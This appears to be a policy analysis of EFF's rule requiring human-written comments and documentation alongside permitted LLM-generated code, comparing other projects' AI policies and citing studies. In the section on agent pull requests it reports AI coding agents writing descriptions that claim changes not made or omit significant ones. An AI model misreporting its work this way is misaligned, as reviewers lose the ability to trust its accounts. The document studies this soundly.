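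Projects disagree about whether someone must compose a text, or only vouch for it, to count as its author. PROJ kept LLVM's rule that the contributor is always the author, so vouching for the text is enough. NLnet Labs' *LLM POLICY* bans generated text, so the human author must also compose it. Rust's developers avoid the word "author" and ban documentation "originally created by an LLM", which they define as text that an LLM generated, even if a person edited it later. They argue that the first draft sets the style, which is very hard to change afterwards.

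In July 2026, the developers of GHC, the main compiler for the programming language Haskell, argued about what counts as human authorship. Peyton Jones (2026), one of the developers, had circulated a draft AI policy. Under a revised draft, people met the standard of "human authorship" for LLM-assisted code or documentation if they carefully reviewed and understood every line, revised it where necessary and took full responsibility for it. Wolfgang Jeltsch called this "outright wrong" because he thought an author is someone who created the work, and a person who only guided an LLM and checked its output is a reviewer.

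Tom Ellis suggested adding "for the purposes of this policy", and Peyton Jones did so. Jeltsch had already objected that this still used the word against its meaning, and had asked why the project didn't admit that it did not require contributors to be authors. Peyton Jones replied that if Claude suggested a one-line change he would have made himself, it would be odd to have to retype it. He wanted a person to take responsibility for every line, and asked for a better word. Jaro Reinders proposed "ownership".

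Jeltsch was right about the ordinary meaning of "author", and "ownership" is a better name for what Peyton Jones wanted. The one-line example is also easier than most, because there may be only one sensible way to write a small fix, so nobody composes much. A page of a manual can be written in many ways, and somebody has to choose the order, the examples and the words.

Sebastian Graf, another participant, saw little difference between guiding an LLM and guiding a person. When he reviews a contributor's code, he tells them what to rewrite, and by the end he considers the code a joint product. Sharing credit may be fair for the content, since a reviewer's demands can shape a whole design, but few people would say that an editor who asked for a new chapter had written it.

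The best reading of EFF's phrase "written by you" is that a person decided what the text should say, composed its sentences and vouches for it. The phrase must require more than vouching, because another guideline already requires contributors to understand, review and test everything they submit, and the sentence about comments would otherwise be redundant. Getting ideas from a model doesn't disqualify a text. Tom, a GHC contributor (not Tom Ellis), defined human-written code similarly, saying that someone might have long conversations with chatbots and even take their ideas, "but then the human, well, wrote the code".

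### Hard cases

The table applies this definition to seven cases. Its last column gives the most reasonable reading of EFF's rule, though in several cases that reading goes beyond what EFF has written.

| Case | Who chose the content? | Who composed the sentences? | Who vouches? | Human-written? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person edits a model's draft | Mostly the model | Mostly the model | The person | No, unless little of the draft remains |
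| A model corrects grammar | The person | The person | The person | Yes |
| A person dictates and a model tidies | The person | The person | The person | Yes, if the model only transcribes and cleans up |
| A model translates | The person | The person in the original, the model in English | The person, if they can read the English | Unclear |
| A person retypes generated text | The model | The model | The person | No |
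| A comment arrives inside generated code | The model | The model | Possibly nobody | No |
| A file instructs coding agents | Either | Either | The person who submits it | Unclear whether the rule applies |

EFF's policy gives no threshold for how much editing makes a model's draft human-written. Suppose a model drafts a 300-word manual section, and the contributor fixes one mistake, cuts a paragraph and rewrites the opening. A strict reader of the policy could reject the section because a model drafted it, while a lenient one could accept it once the contributor had replaced most of the sentences. PROJ allows the edited section if the contributor has also checked that it is correct and relevant. Rust bans it however much the contributor edits. Rust's rule is simpler because nobody has to measure the editing, but oddly, it can ban a document even after the contributor has replaced every sentence,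 when the same words written from scratch would be allowed.

When a contributor writes from a model's outline, the model chooses much of the content but the person composes every sentence. Linebender's developers allow this for documentation but ask contributors to disclose it. It probably satisfies EFF's "written by you" requirement, although the contributor may leave out a warning simply because the outline did.

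Someone who retypes a generated paragraph takes no further part in choosing or composing it, whereas someone who reads the model's explanation, closes the window and writes down what they understood does take part. Rust explicitly allows contributors to learn from generated solutions and then write "something from scratch" in their own style. GCC, a widely used set of compilers, has a stricter rule for code, based on copyright. According to Linuxiac's *GCC Adopts Policy Rejecting Significant AI-Generated Code*, its ban on significant LLM-derived code extends to versions that a person later edited or rewrote. EFF is concerned with who explained the code rather than who might own it, so it has less reason to be that strict.

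Suppose a contributor writes, "The program renew certificate when 30 days is left." A model could correct the grammar to "The program renews the certificate when 30 days are left", which is still the contributor's sentence. It could also produce "Certificates renew automatically 30 days before expiry, ensuring uninterrupted service." This version adds a promise that the contributor never made and that is false if the renewal fails. Whether the edit adds a claim matters more than whether the contributor asked for "grammar" or "polish".

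Real cases can fall between those two. De Icaza disclosed at the top of his blog post about AI contributions that he had used Antigravity, an AI coding tool, to fix his English and deal with repetitive passages. The opinions and anecdotes are his, and correcting typos would not change who wrote the post, but removing repetition means choosing which version of a point to keep. No contribution policy applied to his own blog, but if he had sent EFF a manual page written in the same way, EFF's wording would not settle whether it counted as human-written.

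In the forum thread *Rust-lang/rust LLM policy*, a participant with repetitive strain injury in both wrists asked whether Rust's policy banned speech-to-text software that uses an LLM to correct misheard words. Someone replied that the policy did not mention it and that they would consider it allowed without disclosure. Another participant said the software may work out from context whether a spoken "foo bar" should be typed as `foo_bar` or `FooBar`, but should not substitute a different variable on a guess that the speaker meant that one.

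The same distinction applies to a dictated comment. The sentence is still the speaker's own after a model removes "um" and a false start. But if the speaker says, "Write a comment about why we renew early," they have dictated a prompt, and the model writes the comment. EFF mentions neither dictation nor accessibility, and contributors who can't type for long shouldn't have to guess whether dictated comments are allowed.

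Comments inside generated code will be the most common case. EFF accepts generated code, but models usually include comments in the code they write. The contributor must therefore replace those comments, or ask for code without any and then add their own. This is easy to forget, and a contributor who reads only the working lines might submit a comment that nobody has checked. EFF's rule applies to "all" comments, which makes it stricter than Rust's ban on generated documentation, which names only nontrivial comments, such as those that feed reference pages or run to several paragraphs.

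EFF doesn't say whether a comment still counts as human-written when an editor's autocomplete finishes it. If someone types "Start early: this leaves time to" and accepts "retry", the model has supplied one predictable word, but if they type "Start early" and accept a whole explanation, the model has supplied the reason, which is what EFF most needs from the person. Rust treats autocompleted text like any other LLM text but expects most of it to be trivial, meaning that the alternatives would be nearly identical, and that test would suit EFF too.

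A file such as CLAUDE.md is meant for coding agents, but developers may read it too. The one proposed for Rayhunter would have included notes on building the program and the layout of its code. If that information appears nowhere else, the file is in practice the project's documentation. EFF doesn't say whether an agent may write such a file.

Rust's rule addresses the underlying problem by allowing a file for agents to summarise documentation that people can read, but not to add new detail. The lighter proposal for Rayhunter, a file that only pointed to the contributing guide, would comply. The fuller one would comply only if its notes on building and layout were already in that documentation. Linebender avoids the question by refusing to merge files for agents.

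### Writers working in a second language

Moritz Angermann raised the fairness objection the day after Peyton Jones circulated the first GHC draft. Angermann, who speaks English as a second language, said the draft ignored people like him. If contributors used an LLM to make their own documentation clearer and more idiomatic, he would be "very happy for them to do this", provided they took responsibility for the result.

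Jeltsch replied that people might let LLMs improve their texts and so not learn to write better themselves. Angermann called this gatekeeping. He argued that people can always choose what to learn, and that nobody tells them to give up calculators to protect their mental arithmetic. He later explained that he uses three or four languages on a typical day, often knows a word in one but not another, and is not sure that he thinks in words at all. In his view, using a model to find the English word helps him express a thought he already has.

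Jeltsch's reply is weak when applied to EFF. EFF hopes volunteers will gain experience in developing software, and someone can become an excellent Certbot developer while still making mistakes with "a" and "the". A clumsy sentence in the manual also wastes the time of every user who has to read it twice.

The other Tom made a better argument. He said that people who write documentation choose each word by imagining its effect on the reader, which a model does not do. He also complained that LLM-padded emails had made him read the same points again at greater length, and said that even one robotic phrase in a good paragraph can damage trust. Angermann answered that assistive technology had changed one word in the email he was writing. Tom's argument is persuasive against generated paragraphs, but a writer who accepts one better word has still thought about the reader.

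Peyton Jones had intended to allow such help. He had written earlier that assistive technologies were "explicitly fine" under his draft and had asked for wording that would make this clearer. The argument continued because the participants also disagreed about whether the project should state a preference for human writing. Reinders pointed out that once generated documentation is in the project, people who dislike it can hardly avoid it. Angermann could accept a statement that "some contributors" strongly preferred human-written code, but not that "we" did. Tom proposed attributing the preference to a large part of the community and adding that the project would not compel anyone. By then Jeltsch thought the draft was too diluted to serve as a compromise.

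On 28 July, Julian Ospald and Moritz Angermann published *A shared statement on our environment in the face of LLMs*, which they had worked out over two days of video calls after starting from very different positions. They asked contributors to label generated content, and gave "feeding someone's email into an LLM to generate an answer" as an example of inappropriate use. Jeltsch wrote that the statement largely matched his own views. But Ospald and Angermann had deliberately left out definitions, and Ospald said the project would have to define authorship separately. The two agreed partly by postponing the question of whether a corrected sentence counts as generated.

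The objection has also come up outside Haskell. In *Non-native English speakers and the use of language assistance*, a member of the Julia programming community described spending a couple of hours on a policy proposal, then using AI to make it more precise and disclosing this. Someone told them to "refrain from the use of AI in the discussion". The member distinguished pasting unread output from getting help to express their own argument. A ban on AI in conversation treats both the same way.

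Other projects offer several remedies:

- **Accept imperfect English.** Graphite's *AI contribution policy*, for a free graphics editor, tells contributors to "just try your best" in pull request descriptions and replies, because this is "better than AI babble". AI Contribution Policies' *Human Responsible* (2026), a ready-made policy for projects to adopt, gives the same advice.
- **Accept other languages.** Nelson says Rust's developers welcome messages in a contributor's native language, without an English translation.
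- **Allow translation alongside the original.** Bevy's maintainers ask for both texts. DokuWiki's AI policy, for a program that runs wikis, lets people translate comments if the result reflects their own voice, and suggests quoting the original. rust-analyzer's AI policy, for a tool that helps editors understand Rust code, recommends the reverse: write in your own language and quote the translation.
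- **Allow language help generally.** The Carpentries, which teaches computing skills to researchers, requires contributors to write their own issues, comments and pull request descriptions but lets them use LLMs for translation or copy-editing. Cookiecutter Django's *Generative AI*, for a template that developers use to start websites, lists help with comments in a non-native language among its acceptable uses.

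Linebender belongs in the last group, but its policy is inconsistent about translation. Contributors can correct grammar or reword a sentence without disclosure. One passage allows translated pull request descriptions "with disclosure", while another says translating one's own text usually doesn't require it. Most of Linebender's contributors speak English as a second language, so the inconsistency could affect many of them.

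Including the original text with a translation is a good safeguard in a discussion. Suppose a German contributor writes that a server "muss nicht" restart, meaning it doesn't have to. A bad translation could turn this into "must not restart", which forbids it. A contributor with little English might not notice the error, but a reviewer who knew German could catch it from the original. Rust's developers discourage posting only the translation for a similar reason.

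These remedies work less well for documentation. A maintainer can tolerate rough English in a reply they will read once, but a user of Certbot needs a clear manual, and printing the contributor's German beside each paragraph would be impractical. Bevy's exception doesn't clearly help either, because it appears in the rule on conversations, not the one on documentation. The Carpentries' approach makes more sense for a manual page. The contributor writes the draft, and a model may correct the language. If the contributor can't check the result, someone else must.

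EFF offers none of these remedies. Its ban on replying with "the output of your AI coding tools" might not apply to a separate translation service, but it would seem to apply to the same translation from Claude Code. A careful contributor who struggles with English could reasonably conclude that the policy forbids any help, while a less careful one would use it without disclosing it.

People who follow a strict rule may still be accused of breaking it. Rust's policy warns, without giving figures, that people with English as a second language, neurodivergent people and people who explain too much are the most likely to be accused of writing like an LLM. EFF's page has no such warning, so a contributor who wrote every word of a stiff, formal comment can't point to anything in the policy if a reviewer doubts them.

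## Arguments for and against requiring human-written documentation

EFF lets contributors generate code with LLMs but requires humans to write the comments and documentation, and it gives almost no reason for the difference. In its announcement, EFF explains at some length why generated code is exhausting to review, but it doesn't argue separately for human-written documentation. The closest it comes is a warning that LLM-assisted code may suffer from "hallucination, omission, exaggeration, or misrepresentation". The last two are faults of prose rather than code, as when someone documenting a function that renews certificates wrongly writes that renewal never fails.

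At least four arguments could support the rule. All of them are reconstructions, and EFF has not endorsed any:

- Contributors who have to explain a change in their own words show whether they understand it.
- A person can record intentions that the code does not contain.
- People can run and test code, but a false comment breaks nothing and may go unnoticed for years.
- Reviewers and users spend time reading the text, so the contributor should spend time writing it.

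### What the code does and why

Suppose a program restarts a website's server after renewing its certificate, then checks that the server is running again:

```
# Try to connect three times, a minute apart.
for wait in (0, 60, 60):
    time.sleep(wait)
    if connect_to_server():
        break
```

The comment is true, but anyone who reads Python could work it out from the four lines below it. A contributor who knew why the loop was there might write this instead:

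```
# Small home servers can take nearly two minutes to restart.
```

The original comment describes what the code does, and the replacement gives the reason. *Optimizing Knowledge Utilization for Multi-Intent Comment Generation with Large Language Models* (2025) makes the same distinction and adds categories for how to use the code and how it works internally.

The reason matters when somebody changes the loop. A maintainer who finds the program slow might cut each wait to five seconds. Their test server restarts in one second, so every test passes. On a home server, the program now gives up after ten seconds and reports a failure. The maintainer could have foreseen this from the comment about home servers, but not from the comment about three attempts, which would also now be false unless somebody had updated it.

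A model given only the loop can easily write the comment about three attempts. It might also add a plausible reason, such as "in case the server is temporarily unavailable". That reason is true, but it leaves out the two minutes, which the maintainer needed to know about.

The model could do better with the project's issue history. If a user once reported that their home server took nearly two minutes to restart, the model might find the report and cite it. *Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts* (Sun, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of search. The researchers looked for the reasons behind 63 changes to five popular Java projects in commit messages, issues, pull requests, code reviews and comments. They then built a system that uses an LLM to pick out the sentences that give a change's goal, the need for it or the alternatives. On the 50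 changes held out for testing, it found 93% of the relevant sentences, but only 51% of the sentences it picked were relevant. Its summaries were mostly accurate, and 12 Java programmers found them useful.

The system could find only what people had written down. For 29 of the 63 changes, the researchers found no statement of why anyone needed it. They did not search chat logs or mailing lists, so some of those reasons may be recorded elsewhere, but any reason a model gave from the same public record would have been a guess.

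Their results also count against the argument that people record intentions in comments. Only 3 of the 68 sets of code comments they examined contained any reasoning about the change. Nearly every commit message included the goal of the change, but only 10 of the 63 included the need for it. Most of the sentences about need were in issues (45%) and pull requests (33%). EFF's rule that people must write their own issues may therefore preserve more reasons than its rule on comments.

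A model could also write the comment from the contributor's notes. If the contributor types "home servers take two minutes" into a chatbot and asks for a comment, the result will probably be fine, but this saves very little work because the note was already nearly a good comment.

The argument from intentions is weaker when an agent made the decision. An agent might try the loop with shorter waits, see it fail on a simulated slow machine and settle on 60 seconds. The reason is then in the agent's log, which the contributor may never have read. EFF's rule encourages the contributor to find out the reason, but one who doesn't make the effort may invent an explanation worse than the agent's.

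### Explanations as a test, and the reader's time

A contributor's own explanation can reveal that they misunderstand the code. Someone who generated the retry loop might think the waits are for slow networks and say so in a comment. A reviewer who knew about the home servers would notice the mistake and ask about it. A correct comment written by a model would not have shown the reviewer whether the contributor understood the code. This is a good argument for human-written commit descriptions and comments on new code, because EFF expects contributors to make any later changes themselves.

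Testing whether contributors understand their code doesn't justify requiring human-written documentation in every case. A contributor who offers a generated manual page about an old feature has submitted no new code to be tested on. Also, people who read a comment years later need it to be correct, whether or not it once helped a reviewer assess its author.

The argument about reading time is mainly about quantity. A model can produce a 2,000-word page in under a minute, but a reviewer needs about ten minutes to read it. People who have to write documentation themselves will submit less. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that comments make up a larger share of AI-generated files. It compared 7,471 files that were probably AI-generated with human-written files of similar size from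 the same projects.

The difference may be smaller than it looks. Comments made up a significantly different share of the file, but the number of comment lines did not differ significantly. Mao and colleagues found the AI-generated files by searching for comments such as "generated by ChatGPT". Every project in the sample therefore had at least one person who wrote comments about AI, and many of the files had an extra comment for that reason alone. They did not measure whether the additional comments helped anyone.

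The effort put into documentation is a poor measure of its quality. A contributor can spend an hour writing a page by hand and still produce a confusing one, and carefully correcting a generated page can take just as long. If EFF mainly wants to protect its reviewers' time, it could limit the length of documentation, as it already does for code.

### Comments that nobody can run

A test can catch a change that stops the retry loop from ever connecting, but not a comment that still describes the old wait times, because comments don't affect how the program runs. Someone has to notice the error by reading, and people are not very good at that.

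*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professionals. Participants read short functions and judged whether LLM-generated assertions, lines of code that check a function's result, correctly described what each function did. They recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. For a function that listed the items two lists had in common, 92% of participants accepted the correct assertion, but only 10% noticed that the incorrect one was wrong.

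Most of the assertions came with a comment in English. Even comments that described the assertion exactly did not significantly improve participants' judgement. When a comment left out one of the assertion's conditions, participants were right 54% of the time, versus 63% with no comment, though that difference could be due to chance. They did significantly worse than participants who had an exact comment and were significantly more confident than those who had none.

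Readers do fail to notice faulty explanations, and an incomplete one can make them overconfident. But the experiment used only model-generated comments, and participants might have missed the same omission in a comment written by a colleague.

False text can now mislead coding agents as well. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) describes an example from Supabase, a database service. For 13 days after its developers moved the dashboard to version 19 of React, a library for building web pages, an instruction file for agents still listed version 18. In the researchers' experiment, an agent rewrote working code to match an outdated file. A false note can therefore break the program, whether a person or an LLM wrote it.

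Prose is harder to test than code, but the difference is one of degree. Developers can run the examples in a manual, and *CASCADE* (2026) presents a way to find disagreements between code and documentation by generating tests automatically. Such a test might catch the outdated comment about three attempts a minute apart after somebody changed the waits. It could not confirm that home servers take two minutes to restart, because that is a fact about users' machines. Code can also fail without anyone noticing, as with the backup function that worked for example.org but not for example.com.

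### How often agents misdescribe their changes

Pull request descriptions are a useful check on generated prose because researchers can compare them with the changes they describe. Gong, Pinna and colleagues scored 23,247 pull requests by five AI coding agents in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026). They based the score on whether the description's length suited the size of the change, whether the kinds of file it mentioned had changed, and whether its wording suited the type of task. By this measure, 406 descriptions (1.7%) matched their changes badly, with rates ranging from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot.

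The researchers also classified 432 partly or wholly mismatched descriptions by hand. In 45% of them, the description claimed a change that wasn't there, and in 22% it left out significant changes. Some of the work may have been unfinished, since the researchers advise reviewers to look out for empty changes and phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". Maintainers accepted 28% of the badly matched pull requests and 80% of the others. That may be because they noticed the mismatch, or because the work was poor or incomplete anyway.

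The 1.7% is only a rough estimate. In a sample of 600 that the researchers checked by hand, the score flagged 55% of the clear mismatches, and about a quarter of the descriptions it flagged were not clearly mismatched. The score also cannot detect a false reason. If an agent changed the retry loop and falsely gave slow networks as the reason, the description could still get a perfect score.

*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) is more favourable to agents. It measured how similar descriptions were to the changed code, and agents scored slightly higher than people, averaging 0.94 against 0.93 on one measure and 0.83 against 0.78 on another. But these measures reward repeating the code, so the comment that restates the retry loop would probably score higher than the one about home servers.

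Both results give EFF a reason to make contributors check generated descriptions. But neither suggests that most of these descriptions are false, and false descriptions alone seem too rare to justify a ban.

### Models may document better than hurried programmers

Many programmers dislike writing documentation and leave it until last. A model doesn't get tired or bored, so EFF's requirement may produce worse documentation than a model would write. Whether it does depends on how documentation is judged. Documentation is accurate if its statements are true, complete if it covers what the reader needs, and useful if it helps the reader do something. The comment about three attempts, for example, is accurate but hardly useful.

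The best evidence for this objection concerns the usefulness of generated comments. *COMCAT* (2024) describes a system for generating comments and tests it with 30 developers, half students and half professionals. They did comprehension and debugging tasks on the same code with either COMCAT's comments or the original ones from GitHub. They got 84% of the answers right with the generated comments and 72% with the human ones.

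COMCAT's designers tested their own system and had used experts' judgement to guide what it wrote, so a contributor who accepts whatever comments come with generated code can't count on the same benefit. Still, the human comments were ordinary ones from real projects, which is the right comparison for an objection about ordinary programmers. *The Influence of Code Comments on the Perceived Helpfulness of Stack Overflow* (2025) cites a 2020 study with the opposite result, in which people understood code significantly better with human-written summaries than with machine-written ones. However, the systems of 2020 were far weaker than today's models.

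Including every required entry in a function's documentation doesn't guarantee that a model has written what an expert would. In *CelloAI Benchmarks*, Atif, Chopra and colleagues (2026) had models document functions from particle physics software in a standard format, with an entry for each input and for the result. Most of the newer models included practically every required entry. But when the researchers compared the generated text with experts' comments, on a scale where 1 means the closest possible match in meaning, the best average was 0.62. A low score doesn't prove an error, because two experts might also describe a function differently, and the researchers did not measure how closely experts agree.

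Clearly written documentation can still be inaccurate. In *LLM-Based Code Documentation Generation and Multi-Judge Evaluation*, Ghrab, Dhieb and colleagues (2026) had eight models document a medical physics library and four models grade the results out of 5. GPT-5-nano, a small model, averaged 4.5 for clarity but only 3.2 for faithfulness to the code. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 4.8 for clarity and 4.4 for faithfulness. No people graded the text and there was no human-written documentation for comparison, so the study provides little evidence about whether people would do better.

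*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) compared human-written and LLM-generated instruction files, but tested their effect on coding agents rather than human readers. Four agents attempted 138 programming tasks from 12 projects, each working with the developers' instruction file, with a generated one, and with none. Compared with having no file, the average success rate rose by 2.4% with the developers' files and fell by 2% with the generated ones. Neither change was statistically significant, but the difference between the two kinds of file was.

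Nearly all the files from three of the four models contained an overview of the project, but these overviews did not help agents find the relevant code faster. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend that people write only the instructions that agents need and can't find elsewhere in the project. That advice would also suit comments for human readers, since it favours the line about home servers over the line about three attempts.

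The best reply to the objection is that models are better at writing the documentation maintainers need least, such as descriptions of what the code does. A hurried programmer who knows why a loop is there can write "slow home servers", which helps the next maintainer more than a polished paragraph describing the loop. This reply fails if the programmer doesn't know the reason or doesn't write it down.

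### The rule may leave code with no documentation

Neither version of EFF's policy requires contributors to document their changes, though individual projects may ask them to. A contributor who can't use a model to update the manual might not update it at all.

Coding agents, too, often change code without changing the documentation. De Michele and Tantithamthavorn (2026), in *Documentation Drift in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, examined 29,669 pull requests in which agents changed code between December 2024 and August 2025. In 63.2% of them, the agent changed no documentation file. The figure was 55% for new features and 78% for reorganisations of existing code, and it ranged from 48% for Claude Code to 73% for Devin. *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (2026) reports a similar overall figure, 63.0%, but it uses the same public collection of pull requests, so it is not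 independent confirmation.

These percentages don't show that agents neglect documentation more than people do, because De Michele and Tantithamthavorn had no comparable data for human contributors. Many changes need no new documentation, especially reorganisations that users never see. The researchers also couldn't count code comments, docstrings or manuals on separate websites, but they did count unrelated changelog edits as documentation.

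The researchers also compared how often the code was later fixed. Of the individual code files, 14.1% of documented ones and 15.3% of undocumented ones received a fix. The difference is small, and hurried work could explain both the missing documentation and the fixes. Documented pull requests averaged more fixes to their files within 30 days than undocumented ones, 3.8 against 2.1, but they were nearly four times as large and so had more files that could need fixing.

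The difference in later documentation was much larger. When an agent had changed a file without updating any documentation, a later change to that file came with documentation within 90 days in 24% of cases, compared with 48% when the agent had updated documentation. Differences between projects explain part of this, but a smaller difference remained within the same project. If EFF's rule discourages someone from documenting a change, nobody is likely to add the missing documentation soon.

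EFF has a good argument for excluding model-written documentation that can be derived from the code. A developer who wants to know what a retry loop does can ask a model when they need to know. The model's explanation will be based on the current code, whereas a stored one might be out of date. If the contributor doesn't record the reason for a change, that is a real loss, but a model with only the code couldn't have supplied it either. Reviewers can also refuse to merge a change until the contributor documents it.

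This reply works better for developers than for users. Someone setting up Certbot for the first time needs a manual and may not be able to judge a chatbot's answer. EFF would also be reluctant to send people who want to avoid surveillance to a commercial chatbot.

### People write false and empty comments too

A contributor can comply with EFF's rule by writing a useless comment, such as "loop" above a loop. *The Influence of Code Comments on the Perceived Helpfulness of Stack Overflow* cites a 2021 study in which the most common faults were misleading comments and obvious ones that "restate what the code does". But *On the Quality of AI-Generated Source Code Comments* (2024) reports that, in a sample of 240 comments programmers had written in Java code, more than 93% were judged good enough to serve as a standard for the generated ones.

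EFF could reply that a false comment is easier to investigate if a person wrote it. If a contributor writes that the waits are for slow networks, the reviewer can ask why they think so, and the answer may expose a fault in the code. A contributor who accepted a model's sentence may have no answer. But someone first has to suspect that the comment is false, and the experiment with assertions suggests that people often won't.

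The rule is still defensible despite this objection, because hardly anyone would expect human authorship alone to guarantee good comments. But the objection does show that EFF also needs a standard for what comments contain. On its coding page, EFF requires humans to write the comments but doesn't ask them to give reasons or avoid repeating the code.

### If a ban on LLM code is unenforceable, so is this rule

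EFF said that a blanket ban on LLMs would be impractical to enforce. But maintainers can't prove who wrote a one-line comment any more easily than they can prove who wrote the code below it. If that difficulty is a reason not to ban generated code, it is also a reason not to ban generated comments.

LLM detectors work much better on prose than on code, but they need more text than most code comments contain, though a manual page is long enough. Contributors are also most likely to break the rule by accident in short comments, because generated code usually includes them.

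EFF has a stronger answer, which is that the rule usually requires little work. If EFF banned generated code, contributors would have to do the whole job without LLMs, and many would be tempted to cheat. Under the rule on comments, they may only have to write five sentences themselves. People are more likely to follow a rule that takes little effort, so it matters less that EFF can't catch those who don't. EFF would also lose useful patches by banning generated code, but would lose very little by asking for a few handwritten lines. A long manual takes much more work to write, so the temptation to cheat is greater, though cheating is also easier to detect.

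EFF can therefore defend both allowing LLM-generated code and requiring human-written documentation, but not with the reasons it published. The difficulty of enforcing a ban can't justify treating code and comments differently, because it applies to both. EFF also says that banning a tool goes against its ethos, but its documentation rule bans the tool for one part of the work.

### Generated documentation that a person has checked

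LLVM's rule allows generated documentation once the contributor has checked it. The argument for this rule is that readers need accurate, complete and useful text, and if someone who knows the subject has made sure they get it, it shouldn't matter who wrote it.

A technical writer argues for a similar approach in passo.uno's *You need an AI policy for your docs* (2025). A person would be responsible for the output, and generated pages would go through the same review as any others. Automated checks would look for broken links and, ideally, for commands the model made up. The writer suggests a project might still forbid some uses, such as drafting a full set of documentation from scratch. The writer also claims that people can no longer reliably spot AI-generated text, which is too pessimistic for text the length of a manual page or longer.

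In the retry example, a contributor could give the model a note about home servers and ask for a manual section on renewal. The model would list the settings, probably with fewer gaps than a tired volunteer. The contributor would have supplied the reason and would check the result. Contributors who find English difficult would gain the most.

People who check generated text can miss errors. Participants in the experiment by Kaufman and colleagues missed about half of the incorrect assertions, even though they had been asked to judge whether each one was correct. *Who Writes the Docs in SE 3.0?* (Yamasaki, Joshua et al., 2026) examined what people did after agents had worked on documentation-related pull requests. In 41 of the 119 files that a person edited after an agent, the person deleted nothing. In the 102 files where people deleted no more lines than the agent had added, an average of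 87% of the agent's lines survived. This doesn't prove that people checked carelessly, because they also keep good text and the study did not examine review discussions. The researchers still consider it a reason to worry about how closely people read what agents write.

Omissions are especially hard to check for. Someone reading a fluent page about renewal can easily miss that it should also mention backups, because nothing on the page refers to them. Someone writing from scratch has to ask what the reader needs, though they can forget backups too. None of these experiments compared people who wrote a manual page with people who checked a generated one, which would be the best test of EFF's rule.

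Having a model write documentation and a person check it makes the most sense for reference pages, such as a list of settings and their default values, because models rarely miss an entry and a person can compare each one with the code. Comments that explain why code is written a certain way benefit least, since anyone who knows the reason well enough to check the comment could have written it in about the same time.

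## Disclosing the use of an LLM

EFF can rarely tell from code alone whether an LLM wrote it, so it relies on contributors to say so. Its current coding page requires them to disclose that a contribution is AI-generated or AI-assisted. In its announcement, EFF instead referred to "disclosing when you use LLM tools". The page's wording is about what is in the contribution, while the announcement's is about what the contributor did, so one could call for disclosure when the other does not.

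| Case | Is the contribution AI-generated? | Is it AI-assisted? | Did the contributor use an LLM tool? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An editor's LLM autocomplete finishes a line | Hardly | Perhaps | Yes |
| A contributor writes a fix and a model writes the test for it | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| A chatbot finds the cause of a bug and the contributor writes the fix | No | Perhaps | Yes |
| An agent makes the whole change from one instruction | Yes | Yes | Yes |

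Debugging is the hardest case. Suppose a contributor asks a chatbot why Certbot's renewals fail on one server, learns that the server's clock is wrong, and writes a warning message by hand. They used an LLM tool, but the pull request contains no generated text. The announcement's wording covers this, while "AI-assisted" may or may not. But if most contributors have asked a chatbot something, the broader wording will put the same notice on most pull requests, and reviewers will stop paying attention to it.

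Other projects have tried to set a threshold. ToS;DR, which grades websites' terms of service, requires contributors to disclose AI use in the pull request "without exception", but its *AI Policy* exempts people who use only code completion. Its rule of thumb is that contributors must attribute the work if AI generated more than 20% of it. Hora and colleagues quote several other versions. The maintainers of Keras, a machine learning library, want to know about a coding agent used "in any capacity". The maintainers of Actual Budget, a personal finance program, ask only about a "significant portion". Godot's maintainers define "substantial code" partly by its complexity and risk, but presume that anything under 15 lines is trivial.

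A disclosure rule based on line counts is easy to apply but can miss what a reviewer needs to know. For example, the faulty function that named certificate backups was two lines long. EFF would do better to ask whether the information would change how a reviewer reads the submission. Contributors wouldn't need to disclose an autocompleted variable name, but they would need to disclose a generated test, because it may cover only the inputs that work. They would also need to disclose the chatbot's diagnosis if they never confirmed that the clock was wrong.

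### What disclosure does not settle

Disclosure means telling people that an LLM played a part. Attribution means crediting a particular source, usually by name. Authorship concerns who chose and composed the content, and responsibility concerns who must answer for it. A contributor who writes, "An agent wrote this loop, and I tested it on two servers," discloses the agent's role without naming the product and admits that they didn't compose the code. They are still responsible for it, and under EFF's rules they must still understand the loop and write its comments.

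The maintainers of Requests, a Python library for fetching web pages, sharply separate attribution from responsibility. Contributors may use LLMs but must take full ownership of every line and "remove any LLM co-author tags", which some coding agents add to commits by default. "Co-author" suggests that the tool shares responsibility for the code, which it can't do, since nobody can ask it next year why the code waits 60 seconds. Programmers have long noted where they copied code from, and nobody takes such a note to mean that the source is responsible for fixing bugs.

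Disclosing the use of an LLM doesn't make it allowed. NLnet Labs bans generated code and documentation but still asks people to disclose LLM use when they write to its staff. A contributor who discloses that a patch was generated is being honest but has still broken the rule.

### Where to disclose, and in what form

EFF doesn't specify a place or format for disclosure, or a penalty for omitting it. Of the 281 policies that Hora and colleagues classified, 137 (48.8%) require disclosure, 13 (4.6%) state that contributors need not disclose, and 131 give no guidance. The policies mention a place for the disclosure 105 times, including the pull request description 68 times and the commit message 28 times. Some policies name more than one place, so at least 32 of the 137 that require disclosure name none, like EFF's.

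Polite wording makes it hard to tell whether disclosure is required. Actual Budget's maintainers write "please say so in the submission". Hora and colleagues describe this as a requirement, but *You can contribute if you* (Robles and German, 2026), a study of 209 projects' rules, lists the project's disclosure rule as a recommendation. The policy may have changed between the two studies, but EFF's February request was ambiguous in the same way.

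MicroPython's maintainers use a yes-or-no checkbox on every pull request to ask whether the contributor used AI, according to *the open source world can write its own rules for ai*, an aggregator's summary. The checkbox is quick to fill in and keeps contributors from forgetting to disclose, but a "yes" doesn't distinguish an autocompleted line from an agent's unattended work.

A sentence in the pull request description can be much more useful. PKP asks contributors "if and how" they used generative AI and offers a sample answer from someone who generated the code "because my SQL skills are rusty" and then reviewed and tested it. A reviewer who reads that knows to check the database queries first. WordPress's pull request form asks which tools the contributor used and to what extent, and *Changeset 62049* (desrosj, 2026) added an example disclosure to the form in March.

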